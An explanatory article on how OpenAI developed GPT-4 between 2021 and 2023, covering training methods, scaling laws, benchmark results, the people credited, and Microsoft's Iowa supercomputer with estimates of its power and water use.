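# How OpenAI built GPT-4: people, compute, testing and secrecy, 2021 to 2023

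## What GPT-4 was, and the project's timeline

GPT-4 (short for Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4) is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. It was the fourth generation in a series that began in 2018, and it could take both images and text as input but produced only text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's abilities at length but gives few details about how it was made. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computation, citing competition and safety. Accounts of what the project required therefore rely on OpenAI's scattered remarks, leaks and outsiders' calculations, which are not all equally reliable.

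### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is essentially a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model's first output is gibberish. The developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters very slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this process an enormous number of times is called pre-training, and it produces the base model.

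The score in this exercise is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 4.6 if it was 1%, and zero if it was 100%. The average loss over a large body of text measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. The average never reaches zero because human writing is not completely predictable.

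In *GPT-4*, a summary posted to the forum LessWrong the day after the release, Robert_AIZI (2023) gave the usual explanation for why a model trained to predict text can pass an exam: answering a factual question is one form of completing a text, so a model must be able to do it to predict text well.

Still, a base model is awkward to use. In its launch post, OpenAI described the training text as a web-scale collection that included correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. A base model can respond to a question in the style of any of this text, or follow it with another question. Post-training deals with this, and for GPT-4 the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they rate highly. When OpenAI gave the base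 and tuned models the multiple-choice exam questions, they did about equally well on average. Most of the ability came from pre-training, which is also the more expensive stage.

### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

Researchers usually measure that expense by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For models like GPT-3, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

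GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is the natural baseline for GPT-4. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The approximation puts its training compute at 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and OpenAI's own figure was 3.14 × 10²³. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would take ten years to do that many. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took several dozen times as much compute.

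The case for spending so much more rested on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its training compute, its size or its data. A common form is

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes.

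Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased, by roughly 11 percent for each tenfold increase, and they advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), concluding that model size and training text should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. By their standard GPT-3, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, was much too large for the amount of text it trained on.

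A reduction of a few percent in the loss is abstract, though, and the formula doesn't predict which abilities will come with it. Finding that out requires looking at test results.

### The jump over GPT-3.5

OpenAI compared GPT-4 mostly with GPT-3.5, the improved version of GPT-3 that ran the first ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between the two could be subtle in casual conversation. When human judges saw answers from both models without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts.

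The gap was wider on harder material. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4 percent right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0 percent, so GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, the pass rate rose from 48.1 percent for GPT-3.5 to 67.0 percent for GPT-4.

Scores on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose even more, from 57.1 percent for GPT-3.5 to 92.0 percent for GPT-4, but they are a poor comparison of the two models. OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set (the practice problems that come with it) in GPT-4's pre-training text. It also had GPT-4 write out its working before answering, a method it lists for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5.

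The best-known result came from a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of human test takers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. Eric Martínez disputed the higher figure in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023). Martínez argued that the 90th percentile came from comparison with February sittings of the exam, when many test takers are trying again after failing in July. Against first-time takers, Martínez put GPT-4 at around the 62nd percentile, and also questioned the grading of its essays. The objection to the percentile seems right and matters for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, but it matters less for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, since the 85-point gap does not depend on who else sat the exam.

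Progress was also less even than the bar exam suggests. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, the American graduate-school entrance test, and 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was below the 5th percentile. On the AMC 10, a high-school math contest, it scored 30 out of 150, below GPT-3.5's 36 and the 37.5 a contestant gets for leaving every question blank.

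All these scores are now out of date. Leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU by early 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI was moving its customers from GPT-5 to the GPT-6 family.

### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About spring 2021 | OpenAI begins rebuilding its training stack, the software and machinery on which it trains models |
| About early 2022 | OpenAI trains GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system |
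| 8 August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat, running on an early version of GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 30 April 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4 from ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI removes the last GPT-4 versions from its API |

The first two dates are approximate because they rest on remarks that OpenAI made at the launch. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had rebuilt its whole system "over the past two years" and had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago". Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, also spoke of two years' work while demonstrating the model. CEOInterviews' *Greg Brockman on GPT-4 development* quotes him describing work that began with the training stack and continued through training, the search for the model's capabilities and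 risks, trials with partners, and the tuning of its behavior. The training run therefore took up only part of the two years, and it is hard to say how much because OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the run's start date. A commenter on Robert_AIZI's post suggested February 2022, but reached that date by counting back six months from August, and the six months was only an impression.

GPT-4 finished training on 8 August 2022, according to Brockman, who wrote on 8 August 2026 that it had done so "four years ago today". The system card, the document on GPT-4's risks and safeguards that OpenAI released with the model, had given only the month. When it came out, Robert_AIZI asked what "finished training" meant, since OpenAI had gone on improving the model for months after August, and why OpenAI hadn't written "pre-training" if it meant that.

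According to TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025), a summary of an interview, GPT-4's "initial post-training run" was under way on the same day, 8 August 2022. Each tuning example in that run paired a single instruction with one reply. The model still kept up a coherent conversation over several turns, despite some bugs, which persuaded Brockman that chat was the product to build.

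The two accounts are consistent if pre-training ended on or just before 8 August and the team tuned the new base model straight away. This is quite possible, because a first rough round of tuning is tiny next to pre-training. But Brockman may just as well count that first tuning as the end of training, or the team may have tuned a saved copy of the model while pre-training was still finishing. It is impossible to tell from the interview summary, which is not a transcript and dates GPT-3 to 2019, a year too early. The safest reading is that by about 8 August 2022 OpenAI had a GPT-4 it could talk to and begin to test. This agrees with the system card, where OpenAI dated its work on a safer launch from "early August".

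OpenAI released GPT-4 more than seven months later, after two other products had come out. GPT-4's main training had been finished for almost four months when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the chatbot that made OpenAI famous ran on the weaker of the company's two models. According to TBPN Digest, what Brockman saw in August hastened the decision to release ChatGPT first, as groundwork for a GPT-4 release that OpenAI was aiming at early 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, though most users could not have known this until the companies confirmed it in March.

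Access was limited at launch on 14 March. Subscribers to the $20-a-month version of ChatGPT could use GPT-4 up to a message limit. Developers had to join a waitlist for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Fortune (2023) named the payments company Stripe, the teaching site Khan Academy and the language app Duolingo among the businesses already putting GPT-4 into their products. The standard version could handle 8,192 tokens at a time, and a limited group got one that could handle 32,768, or about 50 pages. Image input, which the launch post had advertised, was at first available to only one partner. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so the shortage of computing power continued after the training run.

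OpenAI retired GPT-4 in stages. *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)* set its last day in the chatbot as 30 April 2025, with the newer GPT-4o as the replacement, and TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* later confirmed the removal. Developers kept access for longer than that, although at launch OpenAI had promised to support the original March 2023 version only until 14 June 2023. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of model retirements, the company shut that version down on 26 March 2026. It shut down the remaining versions on 23 October 2026, a little over four years after the August 2022 date Brockman gave.

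## Organizing the people

Most of OpenAI's staff had some part in GPT-4. The company never published an organization chart for the project, but the several pages of credits at the end of its technical report are almost as useful. Research papers usually give a plain list of authors, but these credits sort people into six workstreams, give the core contributors in each one individual titles, and list the rest by task.

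| Workstream | What it did | Core contributors | All people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Prepared the computer, software and text, and ran the main training | 18 | 68 |
| Long context | Extended the length of text the model could handle | 4 | 8 |
| Vision | Added image input | 14 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | Tuned the base model to follow instructions and refuse some requests | 23 | 71 |
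| Evaluation and analysis | Tested the model and wrote the system card | 14 | 128 |
| Deployment | Ran the model for customers and policed its use | 19 | 68 |

The last column adds up to 381, but the lists contain only about 245 different names because many people worked in several streams. Credits for communications, legal, finance and similar work bring the total to about 280. These counts are approximate because the lists contain errors. Among the staff who tested the model, two people appear twice and one appears by first name only.

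OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, according to press reports, so the number of people named equals roughly three-quarters of its staff. Their share of the company's working hours was probably smaller. Evaluation has the most names largely because OpenAI credited about 60 employees who tried to make the model misbehave, and some of them may have spent only an afternoon on it.

### The leads of pre-training

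The 18 core contributors to pre-training are the best guide to what the main training run required. The grouping below is rough and is not OpenAI's own.

| Area | Leads and their titles |
|---|---|
| The computer | Christopher Berner (supercomputing), Michael Petrov (hardware correctness), Kyle Kosic (uptime and stability), Amin Tootoonchian (model distribution, systems and networking) |
| The training software | Greg Brockman (infrastructure), Chris Hesse and Shantanu Jain (infrastructure usability), Mikhail Pavlov (software correctness), Trevor Cai (throughput), Phil Tillet (Triton) |
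| Model design and optimization | Jakub Pachocki (overall lead and optimization lead), Szymon Sidor (optimization, vice lead), David Farhi (manager of the optimization team), Nick Ryder (architecture and data), Alex Paino (architecture and data, vice lead) |
| The training text | Qiming Yuan (dataset sourcing and processing), Wojciech Zaremba (manager of the dataset team) |
| Coordination | Nikolas Tezak (execution) |

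Ten of the 18 worked on the computer or the software. Throughput is the amount of text the system processes per second, which determines how long a run takes on a given number of chips. Uptime is the share of time that the machine is working. Model distribution means splitting a model that is too big for one chip across many chips. Triton, which Tillet created, is a programming language for writing fast code for graphics processors.

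Petrov and Pavlov were responsible for catching errors that don't necessarily stop a run. A faulty chip can return a wrong number, or a line of code can add up the wrong things, and the loss may keep falling, but more slowly than it should. Weeks of computing can be wasted before anyone notices. OpenAI assigned one of them to hardware errors and the other to software errors, so it evidently took both seriously.

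Optimization here means how training adjusts the model's parameters, including the size of each adjustment and how that size changes during the run. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't feasibly tune these settings extensively on a model as large as GPT-4, so the team had to get them right in advance. This may be why Pachocki was both the optimization lead and the overall lead.

Data has the longest list of contributors within pre-training, with 36 people, 26 of whom did no other pre-training work. Two of the 36, Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, are also listed among OpenAI's four legal contributors. OpenAI licensed some of its training text from other companies, so contracts were probably part of the work. Excluding the 26 data specialists, only about 40 people worked on the computer, the software, the model's design and the training run.

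OpenAI also credits 24 people with "training run babysitting", which meant watching the run and dealing with its failures. They include 15 of the 18 leads, so the people on duty when the system broke were mostly the engineers who had designed it. The other three leads are Berner, who led the supercomputing work, and the two people with "manager" in their titles, Farhi and Zaremba. Even Brockman, OpenAI's president, took part, and he is also credited under hardware correctness, the main post-training runs and the API.

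### Who was in charge

OpenAI named nobody as head of the whole GPT-4 project. Pachocki was overall lead of pre-training. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was overall lead of reinforcement learning and alignment, where Barret Zoph was overall training lead. Vision had four overall co-leads. Sam Altman, the chief executive, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, appear under "additional contributions" with no description of what they did. The credits don't show who decided when to start the run or release the model.

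The workstreams also shared people. Co-founders Brockman and Zaremba had titles in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Four other pre-training leads (Cai, Hesse, Pavlov and Tootoonchian) also had titles in vision. OpenAI listed separate vision teams for data, hardware correctness and babysitting, so the image work evidently involved its own training runs. Four of the nine vision babysitters had also watched the main run.

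Post-training required a different kind of organization. Ten of the 23 titles in reinforcement learning and alignment concern data, and product and operations managers hold several of them. RLHF depends on a steady supply of human ratings, so someone has to write the raters' instructions, build their software and check the results.

### From 31 authors to 280 names

The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors. Comparing that with the 280 people credited for GPT-4 would exaggerate the growth, because the GPT-3 paper described building and testing a base model, with no image input, RLHF or product launch. The closest comparison is with the 68 people credited for GPT-4's pre-training, though it is imperfect because some of GPT-3's authors worked on testing. By this measure the team a little more than doubled, while training compute rose by a factor of several dozen. Most of the other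 new people did work that the GPT-3 paper hadn't required.

The team had also changed since GPT-3. Eighteen of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors appear in GPT-4's credits, but only Berner, Hesse and Ryder were among the pre-training leads. Eight others, including Tom Brown, the first author, and Jared Kaplan of the scaling-law paper, had gone to Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

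OpenAI filled much of the gap with people from its older projects. Seven of the 18 pre-training leads, including Pachocki and Brockman, had co-written its 2019 paper on a system that played the video game Dota 2. Four more, including Paino and Zaremba, had co-written its 2019 paper on a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. Neither project had much to do with language, but the Dota system had trained for ten months on a large cluster, and keeping a long training run going is much the same problem whatever the model is learning.

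### One model for the whole company

OpenAI had little money compared with Google, whose main AI laboratory was DeepMind. In Ochtarcus' *How To Build The Future*, an interview transcript, Altman describes the company in its early days as "far less resourced than DeepMind and others". He expected the larger labs to try many things, so OpenAI would have to pick one and concentrate on it.

Evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026, supports this for the early years. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was to start with seven to ten people. By August 2017, Brockman and Sutskever feared that the data center they needed would alone cost $100 million. In January 2018 Musk, still a backer, wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy,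 an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's carmaker Tesla, agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously. These emails predate GPT-4 by years, so they are better evidence of the company's habits than of any particular decision about the model.

Scaling laws also gave a technical reason to concentrate on one model. By Kaplan's figure, ten times the compute reduces loss by 11 percent. A lab that split its chips equally among ten language models would therefore get ten models with about 12 percent higher loss than one large model, and it could not combine them into the better one afterward. Chips were the scarce resource at the time. In a 2025 discussion among OpenAI researchers, excerpted on the annotated web page *GPT-4.5*, one speaker described OpenAI's work up to and including GPT-4 as largely limited by compute.

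GPT-4's effect on other work is harder to measure because OpenAI hasn't published what it dropped or postponed. Robotics is the clearest case of dropped work. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and Zaremba, who had led it, later managed GPT-4's dataset team. GPT-4 wasn't the only reason for the closure, since Zaremba blamed a shortage of training data for robots.

Robotics may not have lost much by this choice. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalled that the team had spent years on the Rubik's Cube alone. He argued that a robotics company can now take on a wide variety of tasks in months because language models and image recognition give its robots a head start. McGrew is defending a choice he helped make, but it is plausible that the work on language models eventually helped robotics.

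Selling the model also took people away from research. Karpathy had warned in 2018 that building a product from scratch would distract OpenAI from its other work. In 2023, as many people worked on deploying GPT-4 as on pre-training it.

### Could ten people do it again?

In April 2025 OpenAI published a discussion about GPT-4.5, the much larger model it had released that February. Altman talked to Paino, Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had all worked on GPT-4. Paino estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4.

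Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* contrasted this with a remark by Altman that GPT-4 had taken "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort". Altman was probably talking about GPT-4.5, which was the subject of the conversation. Windows Central's version puts the name GPT-4 outside the quotation marks. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the discussion with obvious errors elsewhere, gives almost the same words but ends the sentence with "to do GPT-4.5". Going by the credits, hundreds of people worked on GPT-4 too, but there is less evidence that it took "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

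Paino's estimate is also narrower than it sounds. Paino's example was GPT-4o, a model about as capable as GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained using much of the GPT-4.5 research. According to Windows Central, Paino said that "doing that run itself" had taken a much smaller number of people. An estimate for the run leaves out the people who rate answers, look for dangerous uses, negotiate for data and keep ChatGPT online. Five to ten people would be 25 to 50 times fewer than the 245 in the six workstreams. Compared with the 24 babysitters, or with the 40 or so people in pre-training who weren't data specialists, the reduction is two to eight times, which is still large but much easier to explain.

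Existing code explains part of it. Tootoonchian said OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than any single cluster had, so engineers had to make several clusters work together. Anyone retraining GPT-4 afterward would already have software built for a much larger training run.

Work on GPT-4.5 began about a year before its training run, and the team did several very large trial runs to find out which changes still helped at scale. A team repeating GPT-4 could skip nearly all of this preparation because it would already know a design that works and roughly what loss to expect.

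Deciphr AI quotes one of the speakers explaining that a new generation of machines fails often at first and much less once engineers understand it. The GPT-4 team had to work through that period, but a later team could start with machines whose faults engineers already understood. With a cluster ten times as fast, the later team could also finish in about a tenth of the time, or have time to make a serious mistake and start over.

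All of this assumes that the five to ten people work at OpenAI. Ten equally good engineers elsewhere would first have to write the software, find the text and rent the computer. If Altman's remark really was about GPT-4.5, the saving also didn't carry over to the next model, which took hundreds of people even though OpenAI already knew how to train GPT-4.

### Where they went

Several of the people who had led the work soon left to join or start competitors. Kosic, the uptime and stability lead, and Igor Babuschkin, from the optimization list, joined the founding team of Musk's company xAI in 2023. Kosic returned to OpenAI the following year. In 2024 Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, one of the two alignment co-leads, went to Anthropic, as did Schulman for a few months. Murati, McGrew and Zoph left that September, and Murati then founded Thinking Machines Lab, which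 Schulman and Zoph joined. Shengjia Zhao, who had led the work on GPT-4's reward model (the program that scores answers during RLHF), moved to Meta in 2025.

Rivals wanted these people partly because OpenAI had published so little. But some of what they knew would be hard to write down even if a company wanted to share it. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, one researcher compared judging the health of a training run from its noisy measurements to reading tea leaves. Another, quoted in *GPT-4.5*, estimated that about half of the signs that looked really bad turned out to be harmless. Engineers learn to tell the difference by watching runs, and few people had watched one as large as GPT-4's. Even experienced engineers can misjudge a problem, though. When the GPT-4.5 team voted on the likely cause of a stubborn bug, the true cause got the fewest votes.

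Anthropic is the best evidence that people take this kind of knowledge with them when they leave. It released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, about two years after its founders left OpenAI. But OpenAI kept producing leading models after losing its overall post-training lead, its chief scientist and its chief technology officer, so no one person's knowledge was indispensable.

Much of the pre-training leadership stayed, which helped. Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024, and Paino and Tootoonchian went on to lead parts of GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, who had helped lead the vision team, was chief research officer by the time GPT-4.5 launched, as Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025). Brockman was still president in September 2026, when Thompson published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

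## Building the computer with Microsoft

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a computer that Microsoft built and kept in its own data centers. Microsoft had agreed to supply computing power when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. For a training run like GPT-4's, Microsoft had to buy thousands of chips and make them work as a single machine.

### Why the chips have to be together

Pre-training proceeds in steps. Each step uses a new batch of text to correct the model's parameters, starting from the parameters the previous step produced. To divide the work, engineers put copies of the model on different groups of chips and give each copy a different part of the batch. Each group computes its own corrections, and the groups then average them to keep the copies identical, in an exchange called an allreduce. Microsoft explained the day before GPT-4's release that the allreduce must finish before the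 chips can start the next piece of work.

Network speed greatly affects how long training takes, as a rough calculation for GPT-3 shows. At two bytes per correction, a full set for its 175 billion parameters is 350 gigabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 47 minutes to send that. GPT-3's training took roughly 94,000 steps, so sending corrections at every step would have taken more than eight years. At 400 gigabits per second, each exchange would take seven seconds, for a total of about eight days. Real systems save more time by sending some corrections while the chips are still computing others.

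The network also has to be consistently fast. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* that the slowest transfer determines how long each exchange lasts. One congested link can therefore delay the whole machine.

Chips that share a single copy of the model have to exchange data even more often. An A100, the Nvidia GPU that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so even GPT-3 doesn't fit on one. Engineers can put different layers of the model on different machines, or split one layer among several chips, which must then combine partial results many times within each step.

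For this reason the fastest links are inside the server, where eight A100s typically share a direct connection called NVLink. The University of Tübingen (2026) lists its speed as 600 gigabytes per second for each chip. Microsoft connected the servers with InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Microsoft hasn't published the network's speed for GPT-4's machine, but TOP500's *Voyager-EUS2* entry, for an A100 machine that Microsoft installed in 2021, lists a version of InfiniBand that normally runs at 200 gigabits per second. That is 50 gigabytes per second counting traffic in both directions, a twelfth of NVLink's speed.

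OpenAI had used this kind of arrangement on earlier machines. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), its GPUs could pass data straight to the network card, and the network had enough capacity that engineers didn't need to worry about which servers a job used.

OpenAI kept everything in one place in 2022 for practical reasons, but later used several clusters for GPT-4.5.

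### From the 2020 machine to Iowa

In May 2020, Microsoft announced OpenAI's first supercomputer, which it had built for OpenAI alone. The machine had more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and a 400-gigabit network connection for each GPU server. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world, but never submitted the benchmark result that would have confirmed this.

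OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a later machine than this one. Lockwood, in *Microsoft supercomputers*, quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saying in 2024 that the first system trained GPT-3 and that Microsoft delivered GPT-4's system in 2022. Scott described their sizes only by comparing the first to a shark, the second to an orca and the one after that to a whale. The first used V100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the A100.

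Microsoft did not disclose the location of the computer used to train GPT-4 until late May 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had built a data center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to train the model, according to the Associated Press report *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption* (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023). Smith told an audience that GPT-4 "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines." The site is in West Des Moines, a city of about 68,000 people where Microsoft had run data centers since 2012.

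Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* is a little more cautious, calling the systems there "instrumental" in developing GPT-4. OpenAI may well have run some of its experiments elsewhere, but Smith's account leaves little doubt that the main run took place in Iowa.

The size of the machine is less certain. Microsoft has confirmed only that it connected "tens of thousands" of A100s for OpenAI, in a Bloomberg story that TechCentral republished. The usual figure of 25,000 comes from a leak that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2023. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), a later SemiAnalysis article, also puts about 25,000 A100s at the Iowa site. Patel co-wrote both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The 2025 article names GPT-3.5 as the model trained there, which fits OpenAI's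 account of GPT-3.5 as a test run for its new system.

If the figure is right, the machine was very large for its time. Voyager, the A100 machine from 2021, ranked tenth in the world in a test that used 264 servers, or 2,112 GPUs if each server had eight. GPT-4's machine would have had about twelve times as many GPUs.

Some of the computer may since have been put up for sale. In October 2026 a reseller listed 19,200 used A100s on eBay, in servers with eight 200-gigabit network cards each. Lockwood identified a Microsoft component in the listing and suggested that the servers might have come from Iowa, because the seller's warehouse is in neighboring Minnesota. The component is good evidence that the servers came from Microsoft, but Microsoft had A100s in many places, so the warehouse's location is only weak evidence that they came from Iowa.

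### What "co-designed" meant

OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-4 that it had "co-designed a supercomputer from the ground up" with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Neither company published the design, so the best evidence of what this involved comes from statements by their staff.

OpenAI's main contribution seems to have been knowing what training required. Altman said in 2020 that after learning the limits of each component, OpenAI described its "dream system" and Microsoft built it. Eric Boyd, a Microsoft vice president, recalled asking OpenAI what it most needed from a training cluster. Katie Mayer, who managed the partnership for OpenAI, said the companies worked together to design the systems from scratch and then to manage them. The GPT-4 credits support this, since they list OpenAI's own leads for supercomputing, networking and uptime.

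Microsoft had to make the hardware work at a scale that even the suppliers of the chips and network equipment had never tested, according to its product head, Nidhi Chappell. Nobody knew whether it would break. Microsoft added GPUs in stages, expanding the network as it went and testing the limits of the cooling, the backup generators and the batteries that cover brief power cuts.

Supplying electricity was a particular problem because all the chips started working at once. Microsoft had to change where it put the power supplies and how it positioned servers on the racks. Scott Guthrie, who ran its cloud business, compared the danger to switching on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner in the same kitchen.

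The phrase "from the ground up" probably overstates how unusual the parts were. Guthrie said the project began as something custom, but that Microsoft always meant to offer the same improvements to other customers. Anyone could buy the A100 and InfiniBand, so most of the joint design work probably consisted of choosing standard parts, arranging them and writing software to use them well.

Engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft later worked with engineers from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom to design a new way of sending data between GPUs, described in a paper by Araujo and colleagues. The three chipmakers' network cards now support it. Amin Tootoonchian, who had led systems and networking for GPT-4, co-wrote the paper.

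### How much power it used

Neither company has published the machine's power use, but the leaked chip count allows an estimate. An A100 of the type used in large servers draws at most 400 watts, so 25,000 of them draw up to 10 megawatts. The rest of each server also needs power. Nvidia rated its own eight-GPU A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, about twice the maximum for the GPUs alone.

Cooling and electrical losses add to that. Microsoft (2023) reported that its Iowa data centers used 1.16 units of electricity in 2022 for every unit that reached the computers. The table applies these figures to a run of 95 days, the midpoint of the 90 to 100 days usually reported.

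| What the estimate includes | Calculation | Power | Energy over 95 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 25,000 × 400 watts | 10 megawatts | 23 gigawatt-hours |
| Complete servers | 3,125 × 6.5 kilowatts | 20 megawatts | 46 gigawatt-hours |
| Servers, cooling and losses | 20 megawatts × 1.16 | 24 megawatts | 54 gigawatt-hours |

The last row is probably too high because servers rarely draw their maximum power for months at a time. If they averaged three-quarters of it, the total would be about 18 megawatts and 40 gigawatt-hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated about 19 megawatts for the two data halls that they believe OpenAI used. This gives the lower figure some support, though they may have worked out the number of halls from the same chip count. If the leak is wrong, every figure in the table changes in proportion.

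Even 54 gigawatt-hours was a small amount of electricity for Microsoft, but delivering so much power to a few rooms was difficult. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the company's total electricity use as 18.2 million megawatt-hours in the year to June 2022, and the run would have added about 0.2 to 0.3 percent to that.

### Water

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. For most of the year Microsoft could cool the Iowa machine with outside air, and it drew water only when the temperature rose above 29.3 degrees Celsius (about 85 degrees Fahrenheit). O'Brien and Fingerhut reported that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons into its data centers there in July 2022. That was about 6 percent of all the water used in the district, which also supplies the city's residents.

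The figure covers all of Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, which also served its other cloud customers, so it does not measure GPT-4's water use alone. West Des Moines Chamber's *Microsoft Data Centers* lists three campuses with a planned total of about 3.3 million square feet, while OpenAI is thought to have used only two halls of one building. Not all the water evaporated, either. According to Microsoft (2025), it passes through the cooling system two to five times, and what hasn't evaporated usually goes to the local treatment plant.

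Microsoft's water use was also unusually high in July 2022. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) gave 11.5 million gallons as the monthly maximum for five Microsoft data centers. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the company's sites in the city used nearly 70 million gallons in all of 2024, so the July 2022 figure was about a sixth of the 2024 total.

Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of the water used for the run itself. Its Iowa data centers averaged 0.19 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2022. At that rate, the 46 gigawatt-hours for complete servers would have required about 2.3 million gallons. But this is too low for a run that probably lasted from early May to early August, because Microsoft uses most of its cooling water in hot weather. If the data centers had used all of the year's water within those 95 days, the run would have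 required about 9 million gallons. The true figure is probably between these two estimates. Even the higher one is less than the whole group of data centers used in July alone.

Iowa was a fairly good place to train a model in terms of water use. Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told the Associated Press that Microsoft should train its models there rather than in Arizona, where its data centers use far more water for the same work. Microsoft nevertheless built OpenAI's next large cluster in Arizona, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

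In 2022, the city of West Des Moines and its water utility said they would consider more Microsoft data centers only if the company could significantly reduce its peak water use. Microsoft's next two buildings in the city will use a cooling system that needs little or no water, according to Techstrong IT's *Microsoft moves ahead with zero water data centers in West Des Moines*.

### Compared with the largest sites today

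By late 2025 the Iowa machine was small compared with newer data centers. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data center of Musk's xAI to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

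These counts depend on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. If the true amount were twice as large, the Atlanta site could do only half as many runs. The counts are also for many runs done at the same time. A single run using the entire site would in theory take about 31 hours, but it would take longer in practice because the chips would spend more of their time exchanging results.

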